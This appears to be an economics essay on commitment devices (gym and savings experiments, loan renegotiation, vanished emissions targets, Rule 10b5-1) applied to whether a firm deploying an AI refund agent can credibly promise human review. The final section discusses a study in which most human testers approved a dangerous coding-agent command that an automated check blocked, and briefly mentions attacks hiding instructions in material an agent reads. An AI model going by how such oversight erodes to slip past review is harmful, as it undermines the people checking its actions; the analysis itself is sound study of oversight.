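Researchers often treat take-up of commitment contracts as a sign of self-knowledge, since someone who pays to restrict their future choices presumably expects to choose badly. Carrera and colleagues tested this on 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Each member chose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 paid only if they visited the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. Participants in two of the three waves also made this choice with thresholds of 8 and 16 visits. The conditional payment could never exceed the guaranteed one, so its only apparent attraction was the incentive to exercise.

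The researchers then offered the reverse: a certain $80, or $80 only for visiting *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times.

| Threshold | Took the contract for at least this many visits | Took the contract for fewer visits | Share of those taking "at least" who also took "fewer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 visits | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 visits | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 visits | 32% | 27% | 43% |

People who took one contract, whether to go at least 12 times or to go fewer than 12 times, were more likely than others to take the opposite one too, though nobody can sensibly want to force themselves to do both. In the published version of the study, Carrera and colleagues report that about half of those who committed to going more also committed to going less.

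People may take a contract they don't want for two reasons. Some like saying yes, or assume that a contract must be good if someone is offering it. Others misjudge what the contract is worth to them, and such errors inflate demand for anything that few people want. If only 5% of people want a contract and everyone has a 10% chance of choosing wrongly, then 14% will take it (4.5% who want it and 9.5% who don't).

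Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result. Only 3.5% of participants failed an attention check, and excluding everyone who failed any check lowered take-up of the "fewer" contracts by one percentage point. Participants also weren't simply confusing the two types of contract, because frequent gym-goers were more likely to take the "more" contracts and less likely to take the "fewer" ones.

The researchers also gave a random half of the members information about their attendance. In the later waves, these members saw a graph of their visits over the past 20 weeks, estimated their weekly average, and learned that earlier participants had overestimated their future attendance by about one visit a week. Without any reward, members predicted an average of 11.5 visits in four weeks and made 7.2. The information lowered take-up of the "more" contracts by 8 percentage points, from about 52%.

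If people took these contracts because they knew their own weakness, more self-knowledge should have raised demand. But a member who realizes that she often skips the gym can also see that she may skip it again and lose the $80.

Another measure in the same experiment did detect self-knowledge. Members stated how much they would pay for a fixed reward per visit and how often they would go with it. With a reward of $1 a visit, they expected to go about 12.9 times and so earn about $12.90, but they valued the reward at $18.30 on average. Part of this $5.38 premium may reflect a general liking for rewards, so the researchers also calculated the premium without the $1 offer. The information roughly tripled this stricter measure of what members would pay, beyond their expected earnings, for the push to exercise. A member's premium barely predicted whether they took a contract.

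From these answers and actual attendance, the researchers estimated that members gave future benefits 0.55 times the weight of immediate ones but believed the figure would be 0.84. By these estimates, members recognized only about a third of their bias toward immediate benefits.

When the researchers randomly assigned members to the 12-visit incentive, attendance rose by 3.5 visits among those who had wanted the contract and by 4.0 among those who hadn't. About 35% of those who wanted it missed the target. The researchers estimated that people who took the contract were $18.69 worse off on average, after counting the health benefits. A subsidy of $1.90 per visit would have raised average attendance by as much with less effort, partly because members with an all-or-nothing target put off their visits and crammed them in at the end.

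This was one gym, with $80 at stake, and people may choose more carefully when they have more to lose. The savings experiment also partly conflicts with the gym results. Women whose survey answers showed time inconsistency were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the locked account, although Ashraf and colleagues found no clear effect among men. Some people who ask for commitment know why they need it, but the gym results mean that an observer can't identify them just from who signed.

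The same caution applies to a deployer that signs a promise of human review. Its managers may have foreseen pressure to drop the review, or they may assume it will never come. A deployer that refuses to sign may be careless about mistakes, or it may know that it would break the promise and pay the penalty. An outsider would learn more by asking what the firm expects review to cost a year from now and what it plans to do if a rival stops reviewing.

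People may also commit to impress others. Exley and Naecker (2017), in *Observability Increases the Demand for Commitment Devices*, found that take-up was higher when other people could see the choice. It ranged from 41% to 65% across the groups in their experiment. This makes it harder for researchers to use take-up as a measure of self-knowledge. A deployer may commit to human review solely to impress others, and the promise can still bind if breaking it carries a real penalty. If nothing enforces the promise, the firm can win admiration when it signs and drop the review later.

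### How firms differ from individuals

A firm can be time-inconsistent even if everyone in it is time-consistent. Jackson and Yariv show in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014) that this happens whenever a group's members discount the future at different rates and the group maximizes the sum of their welfare.

Suppose two managers with an equal say run the refund firm. One values each month at 0.9 of the month before, the other at 0.5. (These rates are exaggerated to keep the arithmetic short.) Both follow the consistent pattern of 1, *k*, *k*², so neither ever changes their mind. Their average weights are 1 for this month, 0.7 for next month and 0.53 for the month after, which do not follow that pattern. The calculation below assumes that dropping review in June saves $30,000 and loses $41,000 of business in July.

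| | Value of the June saving | Value of the July loss | Joint decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In May** | $21,000 | $21,730 | Keep review |
| **In June** | $30,000 | $28,700 | Drop review |

The patient manager wants to keep the review in both months, and the impatient one wants to drop it in both. The joint decision changes because in May the impatient manager cares very little about June or July, so the patient manager has more influence over the plan. By June, the impatient manager cares a great deal about the saving.

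Jackson and Yariv also asked people in a laboratory to choose on behalf of others with differing tastes. About three quarters of these choosers were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

So a firm may need a commitment device even if no individual manager does. But the two managers won't both ask for one, because in May a binding promise to keep the review is worth $6,210 to the patient manager and costs the impatient one $4,750. When a firm appears to bind itself, one manager, while she still has the votes, may be binding another. Bryan and colleagues exclude such strategic moves from their definition of a commitment device, so the experiments on savers and smokers provide little evidence about them.

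A group can also undo its members' commitments. *Government Policy with Time Inconsistent Voters* (Bisin, Lizzeri and Yariv, 2015) models people who try to restrain their spending by holding assets that they can't easily sell. When they later want the money, the government runs up debt to satisfy them. Foreseeing this, they lock away more, which leads to still more debt. Something similar could happen in a firm if a refund department locked its review threshold and senior managers, under pressure to cut costs, kept granting exceptions.

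Organizations more often impose commitment on their members than seek it for themselves. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, argues that even naive people may end up with useful restrictions because they join organizations that have served their members well. One of his examples is factory discipline, under which workers give up control of their pace and conduct for fixed hours each day. A refund firm can similarly stop a hurried clerk from skipping a review. Its top managers have no employer to restrain them, although a board or an owner may partly do so.

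Firms have one advantage over individuals because they can spread the cost of a contract over thousands of refunds, whereas a $5 fee could wipe out the benefit of committing to a single one-hour task. Spreading the cost helps only if the total benefit is large. The impatient managers would pay at most $3,000, which a few hours of a lawyer's time could use up.

### Who would pay a firm to be bound

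If firms rarely want commitment for its own sake, they will mostly accept it when a lender, a customer or an insurer offers them something in return. Bryan and colleagues exclude such paid arrangements from their definition of commitment. They admit that the line is blurred, because a loan gives the borrower cash now but also forces regular repayments, and whether it counts as commitment depends on whether the borrower wanted that discipline.

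Casaburi and Macchiavello (2019), in *Demand and Supply of Infrequent Payments as a Commitment Device*, studied Kenyan dairy farmers who deliver milk every day and can be paid either daily or in a lump sum at the end of the month. Waiting helps them save for large purchases. When waiting cost them nothing, 93% chose it, the highest take-up in the list that Carrera and colleagues compiled. Farmers also accepted sizable costs to be paid less often.

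However, a farmer who waits has to trust the buyer to pay. Casaburi and Macchiavello found that poor contract enforcement limited competition among buyers to offer delayed payment. The farmers run small businesses, so they are a little more like firms than gym members are, but each still mostly manages a household's money. A deployer is in the milk buyer's position. It may have customers who would pay for a promise of review but be unable to sell it to them because they have no reason to believe it.

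Committing to human review when its competitors do not would cost the refund firm $20,000 a month, so that is its price for being bound. Some potential payers have more reason than others to cover it.

- **Customers** have the most direct interest. The payment comes to $2 for each of the 10,000 large refunds, so shoppers as a group gain if review spares them more than that in wrongly refused claims. If the firm takes 400,000 orders a month, an extra five cents of profit per order would be enough.
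- **A lender** could pay through a lower interest rate in return for a loan covenant, a term that restricts what the borrower may do. On a $10 million loan, $240,000 a year is 2.4 percentage points of interest. But the bound firm earns less than it would if it dropped review, which makes it a worse borrower. The lender would want the covenant only if unreviewed refunds carried some larger risk, such as a ruinous lawsuit.
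- **An insurer** that covers only the firm's own fraud losses would save $10,000 a month if the firm kept its review. A discount of that size merely restores an incentive that the firm had before it bought the insurance. The insurer has reason to offer more only if its policy also covers claims by customers.

A lender or insurer will therefore pay for review only if it would bear some of the losses from dropping it, and in the refund example shoppers bear most of those losses. If the law made the firm liable for wrongly refused claims, an insurer covering that liability would have a financial reason to pay for review.

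A government can also offer companies permission instead of money in exchange for accepting review. Legion and Doctronic accepted Utah's review thresholds in return for legal relief. This is direct evidence that companies deploying AI will accept binding review if they get something in return. It doesn't show that either company wanted to be bound, because the thresholds came with the permission.

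Statements of intent, such as those in VentureBeat's surveys, don't show whether firms want to be bound either. A firm that plans to keep human approval can drop the plan without penalty, and the gym members' plans were too optimistic by more than half. An insurer could get a better answer by offering deployers a binding review threshold with a randomly chosen premium discount, which for some would be zero. Deployers that signed without a discount would be most like the savers who locked up their money at the ordinary interest rate. Even then, given the gym experiment, it would be worth checking whether the same firms would also sign a contract to review less.

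## How commitments fail after they are made

A deployer that accepted a binding review threshold without a discount would probably mean to keep it, but could still fail to. Most of the Philippine smokers who staked their own money on quitting presumably meant to quit, and two thirds of them failed. A commitment can fail in at least five ways. The penalty may be too small, or whoever could collect it may agree to waive it. The promise may lapse without anyone noticing. The deployer may have kept a right to cancel, or it may follow the rule exactly while the review becomes worthless.

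### Penalties that are too small

For *When Commitment Fails* (2018), John worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to offer a savings account that required fixed weekly or fortnightly deposits. Clients chose a goal, such as school fees, and a penalty that would go to charity if they gave up. The minimum penalty was 150 pesos, or 250 for larger goals, which was roughly a day's wage. Clients who fell three deposits behind were in default.

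Of the 423 people who received the offer, 114 accepted, and 63 of those (55%) defaulted. Bad luck explains few of the early failures. Clients reported emergencies such as illness or a lost job at a rate of about 2.8% a week. At that rate, about three of the 114 would have stopped after the opening deposit, but 35 did. Only 10 clients defaulted after making more than five deposits.

John's explanation is that people only partly foresee their own impatience. A penalty works if it is bigger than the gap between the sacrifice of saving and what the future benefit seems worth when the time comes to save. Because an emergency may force the client to pay the penalty, the best choice is the smallest one that works. But a client who slightly underestimates their impatience will choose a penalty that is slightly too small, and will end up paying it without having saved anything. Clients who see their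 weakness clearly may decide that an effective penalty is too risky and turn the account down.

The refund firm's impatient managers could easily make this mistake. In June, dropping review gains them $30,000, and they count the $45,000 loss in July at half its value, or $22,500, so only a penalty above $7,500 will stop them. Suppose that in May they expect to count the July loss at 0.6 of its value. They then expect dropping review to look better by only $3,000, so they agree to a penalty of $3,500. In June that penalty is too small to stop them, and they drop the review and pay it.

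The savers' choices fit this explanation. Four in five chose the smallest penalty the bank allowed. Among people whose survey answers showed time inconsistency, those who reported stronger temptation were less likely to open the account, but chose higher penalties if they did. The result on penalties comes from only 109 accounts, and John calls it suggestive.

The offer still raised average savings at the bank by 429 pesos, compared with 27 pesos saved in the control group. So a commitment device can look successful on average even when most of the people who choose it lose money.

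People seem to follow through more often when the stakes are larger. John compared follow-through rates in earlier experiments and found that rates well below half were common. The Indian data-entry workers were an exception, at 97.4%. Missing a target cost them half their pay for the day, and they had set themselves modest targets. That supports Strotz's advice to choose a plan one will actually follow.

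Raising the penalty only part of the way can make things worse. If a trade association required the refund firm to set a penalty of at least $6,000, its managers might still sign, drop the review, and pay the larger penalty. A fixed penalty also becomes a weaker deterrent as the firm grows. If the firm handled 15,000 large refunds a month instead of 10,000, it would gain $45,000 a month by dropping review. A penalty of a little over $3 for each unreviewed refund would rise along with that gain.

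### Waivers

Now suppose the refund firm must pay its insurer $50,000 for every month without review. Dropping review would save the firm $40,000 a month and cost the insurer, which covers the firm's own fraud losses, $10,000. The penalty is large enough that the firm won't breach the contract, but it can offer the insurer $25,000 a month for a waiver, which leaves each of them $15,000 better off. Any fee between $10,000 and $40,000 would benefit both. Shoppers whose valid claims the agent refuses have no say in the deal.

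Economists have studied the same problem in contracts that firms sign to influence outsiders. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, considers an established firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of the market. If the competitor enters anyway, the firm and its workers can rewrite the contract to suit them both. When the firm and its workers have the same information, the competitor can expect them to do this, so the contract doesn't deter it. Similarly, shoppers who expect the insurer to grant a waiver have little reason to trust the refund firm's promise.

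Dewatripont finds that private information can make such a contract hold. The refund firm's insurer, for instance, may not know why the firm wants a waiver. The agent may have improved, or a rival may have dropped its review while the agent still makes as many mistakes as before. An insurer that can't tell which is true might refuse the waiver or ask for more than the firm will pay, and the contract would then continue to protect the shoppers.

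The law offers them less protection. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, point out that courts don't usually stop the parties to a contract from replacing it by mutual agreement, and that this freedom can leave the parties worse off at the outset. The refund firm would be worse off if shoppers would have paid for a promise that nobody could waive.

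Such changes are routine in loan agreements. *Renegotiation of financial contracts* (Roberts and Sufi, 2009) followed 1,000 agreements between lenders and listed American companies, made between 1996 and 2005. In 75% of cases, the parties changed the amount, interest rate or maturity before the loan was due. They did so in over 90% of loans of more than one year and 96% of loans of more than three years. On average, the first change came before the loan was halfway through its planned life. A later study by Roberts, *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting*, found that the parties to a typical bank loan renegotiate it every nine months and also make significant changes to its covenants.

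Fewer than 18% of the changes to loan agreements that Roberts and Sufi found were connected to a missed payment or a broken covenant. More often the borrower's finances had changed, or credit had become cheaper or scarcer. Lenders usually charge a fee for an amendment, and they may also get a higher interest rate or more collateral.

A covenant requiring human review might be easier to waive than the terms in that study. Changing a loan's interest rate or maturity often requires every lender's consent, but a simple majority can usually waive lesser terms, and a rule about refunds would probably be one of them. The lender's main threat, calling in the loan, is also weak. It may frighten a borrower beforehand, but the lender has good reason not to carry it out if doing so would ruin a customer that could otherwise repay.

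Some waivers are efficient, meaning they save more than they cost everyone affected. If the refund agent has become so reliable that reviewers no longer catch anything, a waiver saves $40,000 a month and harms nobody. If dropping review costs the insurer $10,000 and shoppers $50,000, the same waiver saves $40,000 but does $60,000 of damage. The firm and the insurer would agree to the waiver in both cases, so an outsider can learn very little from their agreement. It would be better evidence if the insurer also had to pay for wrongly refused claims, because the firm and the insurer would then bear all the waiver's costs.

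### Promises that lapse unnoticed

A firm can drop a commitment without a waiver if nobody remembers it. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) checked what happened to the targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020 that 1,041 companies had reported to CDP, an organization that collects climate disclosures. They counted a target as "disappeared" if the company kept answering CDP's survey but stopped reporting on the target before the final results were due, without having reported meeting it.

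| Outcome | Companies | Share | Companies whose outcome the media covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 61% | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8% | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 31% | 0 |

Some of the companies whose targets disappeared had replaced them with more ambitious ones for later years. Others probably expected to miss theirs. The researchers could calculate the results for some of the disappeared targets from the companies' reported emissions, and 63% of those would have failed. The pandemic explains little, since only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020.

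Jiang and colleagues found that the companies that missed their targets saw no significant change in their share prices, in how favorably the media covered their environmental record, in their environmental ratings or in the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Announcing the targets had brought better media coverage and higher ratings, though no detectable rise in share price. A company could therefore benefit from a promise in the first year and face no measurable penalty for breaking it later.

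Admitting failure may even have hurt companies. The media covered three failures, all at companies that had admitted them in their own reports, though only a third of the failed companies whose reports the researchers found had done so. Headlines mentioned the failures at two of the three, FedEx and Kraft Heinz. Their shares then did 4% to 6% worse than expected over about two weeks, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases are weak evidence, but they would give a manager who read about them a reason not to disclose a failure.

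The refund firm might promise on its returns page that a person approves every refund above $200. That line could disappear in a website redesign, and the firm could remove the reviewers some weeks later. Few shoppers make large claims often enough to notice a change, and those who are refused can't tell whether a person looked at their claim. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies report on their emissions targets on fixed dates, as they do with earnings. If the refund firm had to publish its review figures every January, a missing report would attract attention.

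Making a commitment public isn't always enough to preserve it, as the end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance shows. Banks launched the alliance in 2021 under a United Nations program, UNEP FI, and promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. It grew to nearly 150 members. In March 2024, UNEP FI (2024) announced that members had voted to reinforce their commitments. Thirteen months later, they voted to remove mandatory targets (Global Trade Review, *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals*). By then, Donald Trump had won the US presidential election, and the six largest American banks and several Canadian ones had left.

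Barclays followed in August 2025, explaining that the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition". On October 3 the alliance shut down after a final vote, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Each departure gave the remaining banks less reason to stay, much as one refund firm's decision to drop review makes it harder for the other to keep it. But politics and law also mattered. Insurance Journal (2025) notes that some US lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust rules, so the collapse cannot be attributed to competition alone.

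The news covered the whole episode, but the banks' individual promises are now harder to follow. UNEP FI still publishes guidance on setting targets, but its archive of the alliance's progress reports ends in October 2024. Anyone who wants to know whether a former member has kept its targets has to check that bank's own reports.

### A right to cancel

If members can leave an alliance, they can escape its promises. American executives long had a similar way out of commitments to sell their own shares. Executives may not trade while they know important news that the public does not. Because they often know such news, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created Rule 10b5-1 in 2000. It lets an executive who has no such news set up a plan to sell shares on future dates. The plan is then a defense against a charge of insider trading, whatever the executive learns before the sale.

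An executive's plan to sell shares on a set date works as a precommitment only if the executive can't cancel it, and executives could. Cooley PubCo (2021), a law firm's blog, describes how an executive at a drug company could exploit this by scheduling a sale for a date before the results of a drug trial come out. The executive lets the sale go ahead at the old, high price after learning privately that the drug is failing, or cancels it and keeps the shares if the drug is working.

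Companies rarely disclosed cancellations, so *When and How Are Rule 10b5-1 Plans Used for Insider Stock Sales?* (Fich, Parrino and Tran, 2023) looked for sales missing from chief executives' regular patterns. Adjusted for market movements, share prices fell 1.3% in the 20 trading days before a missing sale and rose 1.6% in the 20 days after, so the executives seem to have known when to wait. Some may have used a limit order, an instruction to sell only above a set price, instead of cancelling, and the researchers could not tell which had happened.

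The plans restrained executives somewhat. In the 40 trading days after a sale, prices fell by an average of 1.0% if the sale was part of a plan and 2.3% if it wasn't. But the plans seem to have worked least well when the executive had the most to gain. Among the quarter of sales that were largest relative to the executive's wealth in the company, the fall was 2.9% with or without a plan.

Executives could also adopt a plan and sell almost immediately. In *Gaming the System*, Larcker, Quinn and Tayan present evidence that some used the plans for large, opportunistic sales. Knowledge at Wharton, citing the same research, reports that 38% of the plans adopted in a given quarter led to a sale before that quarter's earnings came out.

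In December 2022, the SEC introduced a rule that directors and officers must wait at least 90 days after adopting or changing a plan before the first sale. As the law firm Davis Polk explains, the wait continues until two business days after the company files its results for that quarter, up to 120 days. The SEC also banned overlapping plans, which had let executives choose between sales, and required companies to disclose when executives adopt or end a plan.

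Kim, Kim and Rajgopal (2025) found in *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment* that the share of plan sales made within 90 days of adopting the plan fell from 31.1% to 1.7%. Executives also became less likely to sell under a plan just before disappointing earnings. A modest drawback was that share prices became somewhat less efficient at the companies the change affected most.

However, the waiting period restricts how executives enter a plan but not how they leave it. Kim and colleagues found that share prices still tended to rise after executives ended their plans. Without a complete record of earlier cancellations, they could not tell whether the new rules had reduced the problem. Companies report a cancellation only in their next quarterly or annual filing, and the researchers suggest that faster disclosure might help.

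A refund firm that promised human review "until further notice" would keep a similar option. It could benefit from shoppers' trust while review was cheap, then withdraw the promise once a rival made review expensive. AI developers' safety pledges can have the same weakness. Anthropic, for example, dropped its commitment to pause development.

For the refund firm, a delay would help most if it applied to ending review. Suppose both firms review large refunds and make $100,000 a month each. A firm that secretly drops review makes $130,000 a month until its rival responds, and $70,000 after that. If it has to give 90 days' public notice, the rival can arrange to drop its own review on the same day. The first firm then goes straight from $100,000 to $70,000, so it has no reason to give notice. The delay is less useful if the rival has already dropped its review, because it then costs the first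 firm $20,000 a month for three months and review ends anyway.

### Keeping the letter of the promise

A firm can also fully keep its promise and still give people little of what they expected. John's experiment included a second account that, like the one in the earlier Philippine study, restricted withdrawals but required no further deposits. Of the 92 clients who opened one, 79% never made another deposit, which the contract allowed. Only five clients reached their savings goal.

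Fich and colleagues found signs of a similar problem in sales under executives' trading plans when the executive had a lot of money at stake. An executive can let every scheduled sale go ahead but influence the company's reported earnings around the sale date. The sale then follows the plan, but the plan no longer separates it from what the executive knows.

The banks' climate promises also seem to have changed little while they were in force. Sastry, Verner and Marques Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, found that banks with net-zero commitments neither cut lending to the industries they had targeted nor lent more to renewable energy projects. Their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets or reduce their emissions. The estimates are precise enough to rule out even moderate effects. Many of the interim targets were for 2030, so the banks could say that the results were still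 to come, but the alliance closed before then.

A commitment to human review is most likely to fail because reviewers approve requests by reflex, as Anthropic suspects many Claude Code users do. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, so other measures are needed to tell whether reviewers are paying attention.

The refund firm would find this tempting. If its reviewers earn $24 an hour, the $4 cost of a review pays for ten minutes. Cutting that to 30 seconds lowers the cost to 20 cents and saves $38,000 a month. Even if such quick reviews catch nothing and the firm bears the full $10,000 in extra mistakes, it comes out $28,000 ahead. Dropping review altogether would save only $2,000 more and would break the firm's promise.

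### Which test each failure breaks

These failures correspond to the four tests of a credible commitment, and many real cases fail more than one. The banks, for instance, could vote together to loosen their rules, and each could also leave on its own.

| Failure | Test it breaks | What an outsider could ask |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty is too small | Does a breach cost more than it gains? | Does the penalty grow with the number of refunds? |
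| The parties agree to a waiver | Does anyone gain from enforcing it? | Do the people who agree to a waiver bear all its costs? |
| The promise lapses unnoticed | Can others see a breach? | When must the firm next report, even if it has failed? |
| The firm cancels | Can the firm amend the rule alone? | How much public notice must it give? |
| Only the letter survives | Can others see a breach? | How long do reviewers spend on a claim, and how often do they refuse one? |

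A waiver passes the third test because the firm can't change the rule without the insurer's agreement. It fails the fourth because the insurer earns more by selling the firm a release from the contract than by enforcing it. Reflexive approval is a visibility problem because an outsider may be able to confirm that a person approved a refund but not that the person read the claim.

A firm that can't easily escape a commitment one way may try another. Jiang and colleagues found that more emissions targets disappeared and fewer were met in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure or a carbon price. One explanation they offer is that companies under more pressure found it less damaging to let a target disappear than to miss it openly.

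But firms and executives don't always find a substitute. After the SEC tightened its rules, the executives who had been quickest to sell under their plans made fewer plan sales, but their other sales stayed fairly steady. Those other sales had always been open to them, whereas 30-second reviews would give the refund firm a new saving, worth the same whether the penalty for dropping review was $3,500 or $500,000.

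## How strict the threshold should be and what it should measure

Before the refund firm looks for someone to enforce its promise, it has to decide how much freedom to leave itself and exactly what to promise. It will waste money if it promises too much review and its agent then improves. If it promises the wrong kind of review, it can meet the promise with 30-second approvals.

### A rigid rule or the firm's own judgment

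Let *q* be the chance that the agent has become so reliable that reviewing large refunds no longer catches any mistakes. If it is that reliable and the firm is still bound to review them, the firm wastes $40,000 a month on reviewers. If it isn't and the firm drops review, suppose the extra mistakes cost the firm $10,000 a month and shoppers $110,000. Subtracting the $40,000 saved on reviewers leaves a net harm of $80,000 a month.

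A firm that uses its own judgment will drop review either way, because it gains $40,000 a month if review is useless and $30,000 if it isn't. In tens of thousands of dollars a month, discretion has an expected cost of 8(1 − *q*) and a rigid rule has an expected cost of 4*q*. The rule is better when

8(1 − *q*) > 4*q*,

which means when *q* is below two thirds. The impatient managers, who counted only the firm's own money, would pay for a binding device only if *q* was below one in six. So there is probably a wide range in which a rigid rule would be good for everyone combined and the firm would still turn it down.

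The two-thirds figure depends heavily on the harm to shoppers. If they lose $50,000 a month instead of $110,000, the net harm is $20,000 and the rule is better only when *q* is below one third.

How long the rule lasts also matters. If the agent has a 5% chance each month of becoming reliable enough, *q* passes two thirds in the 22nd month. A rigid rule written today should therefore expire before then, unless someone has evidence that reviewers are still catching mistakes.

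### Paying to leave

The firm usually knows more about its agent than any outsider, and charging it a fee to skip review makes use of that knowledge. For example, the firm could be allowed to skip review in any month by paying $35,000.

| Effect of dropping review for a month | Review still needed | Review useless |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's gain before the fee | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Firm's gain after the fee | −$5,000 | $5,000 |
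| Gain to everyone combined, if shoppers receive the fee | −$80,000 | $40,000 |

The firm now leaves only when it should, and nobody else has to judge how good the agent is. Even if the firm had to burn the $35,000 instead of paying it to shoppers, it would waste slightly less than if it spent $40,000 on pointless review.

Any fee between $30,000 and $40,000 works. The width of that range, $10,000, equals the part of the cost of mistakes that the firm bears itself. The $110,000 that shoppers lose doesn't affect it. If an insurer covered the firm's fraud losses, the firm would gain $40,000 in both cases, and no fee could separate them.

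Small changes in the business can also push the fee out of the range. A fee of $3.50 per refund would rise as the firm grew, but it would be too high if the cost of a review fell to $3.40. The firm would then save only $34,000 by dropping useless review, so it would stay and keep paying for the reviews. Competition also moves the range. If faster refunds also won the firm $15,000 a month in profit from its rival, the fee would have to be between $45,000 and $55,000.

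A one-time fee for leaving permanently is even harder to set, because the firm compares it with the total savings it expects. A firm that is merely tempted to leave and expects to save for 14 months gains $420,000. A firm whose review is useless, but which plans to replace its whole refund system in ten months, gains $400,000. Any fee high enough to keep the first firm in would also keep the second one in.

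If the fee is too low, the firm always leaves, which costs an average of $40,000 a month at *q* = 50%. If it is too high, the firm is back to a rigid rule, which costs an average of $20,000 a month at the same *q*. Setting the fee too low is the more expensive mistake as long as *q* is below two thirds, so in that range whoever sets it should err on the high side.

Lohmann (1992) analysed a similar arrangement for central banks. A government can keep inflation low by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but that banker will respond too little when a shock hits the economy. If the government can dismiss the banker, but only at some loss to itself, the banker gives in to the government after extreme shocks and otherwise sticks to the strict policy.

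In a later article, Lohmann argues that the penalty for overriding such an institution is neither zero nor infinite. It depends on the audience, because the public punishes some departures and doesn't notice others. A firm therefore can't choose the size of an exit fee that consists only of lost reputation. The refund firm couldn't set it at $35,000, because a departure might cost far more if it made the news and nothing if nobody noticed.

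Relying on reputation can also make the expectation of an exit self-fulfilling. Suppose the formal fee is only $20,000, but a firm that leaves also loses $15,000 a month in business from shoppers who trusted its promise. Together these outweigh the $30,000 temptation. But if shoppers come to expect the firm to leave, it has already lost that business. Only the $20,000 fee remains to deter it, so it leaves.

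### Setting a minimum

So far the firm has reviewed either every large refund or none of them, but it could choose any dollar threshold. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies a comparable choice for a person who is tempted to overspend but will later learn how badly they need the money. Other people can't verify that need, so a contract can't refer to it, and the person has to decide in advance which options to give up.

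The best plan always includes a minimum level of savings, and under certain conditions it needs nothing else. The people who want to spend the most want to spend more than the plan's designer would approve of in any circumstances, so giving them extra freedom does no good. At lower levels of spending, some freedom is useful because a person who wants to spend a little more may have a good reason.

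For the refund firm, the equivalent is a cap on how high managers can set the dollar threshold, which guarantees a minimum amount of review. Suppose that evidence about the agent could support any threshold from $200 to $1,000 with equal probability, and that managers always want a threshold 50% higher than the evidence supports. If the harm from a wrong threshold grows with the square of the error, the best cap is $750. Managers hit this cap whenever the right threshold is above $500, and in those cases the right threshold averages $750. The cap roughly halves the average squared error compared with either a fixed threshold of $600 or a cap of $1,000.

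The more managers are tempted to set the threshold too high, the lower the cap should be. If they wanted twice the justified threshold, the best cap would fall to about $667. Amador and colleagues likewise find that a person should have less freedom as the disagreement grows relative to the range of things the person might learn.

Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* corrects two of the results. One correction applies when a person faces only two possible situations, as the refund firm does when review is either needed or useless. The best contract may then include a penalty that destroys money, much like the burned exit fee.

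These models assume that somebody can enforce the minimum. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) drops that assumption and studies governments, which can always overspend and accept the consequences. In 2015, 92 countries had fiscal rules such as deficit limits, up from seven in 1990, but governments comply with them only about half the time.

Halac and Yared find that a limit should be looser when penalties are weak. The refund firm gains $3 for each large refund that needs review but doesn't get it, so a maximum penalty of $20,000 a month can enforce at most about 6,600 reviews. If the firm promises to review all 10,000 refunds above $200, it will break the promise, because skipping those reviews gains it $30,000. If it raises the threshold until only 6,000 refunds qualify, skipping review gains it $18,000, which is less than the penalty. Those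 6,000 are also the largest refunds, where a mistake probably does the most damage. If the available penalty later increases, the firm should lower the threshold again.

In their model, the best penalty is also either zero or the largest available, because a penalty hurts society as well as the government. That reasoning is weaker for a fee paid to shoppers, and such a fee can sensibly rise with each skipped review.

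When penalties are weak and emergencies are rare, it can be best to set a strict limit and let the government break it in an emergency and face the full penalty. For the refund firm, a product recall that brings months of claims in a week might be such an emergency. But a breach can set a precedent. Halac and Yared mention that Chile's government broke its fiscal rule in 2009 and the next administration continued to ignore it.

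### Whether human approval is worth protecting

The calculations assume that reviewers catch the agent's mistakes. Anthropic tested this for its coding agent before making automated checking the default. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not for which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it could do no harm.

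Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout.

People caught six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. Requiring human approval in addition to the automated check would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

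The testers had no codebase of their own to protect, which may have made them careless. Each also saw only one dangerous command, after a series of prompts that gave them little reason to expect it, although that is true of ordinary work too. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also stands to gain from the result, since it says fewer interruptions make its models more practical for tasks that take hours. Its data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, the people who chose each mode may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

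The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests wear people down and that the automated check is an improvement. But he points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim to have largely stopped attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads.

Even allowing for all this, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss. It is good evidence against frequent yes-or-no prompts that interrupt people trying to finish something else. It is much weaker evidence about the refund firm's reviewers, who have ten minutes for each claim and no task of their own waiting on the review. They could easily fall into the same habit if the firm cut those ten minutes to 30 seconds.

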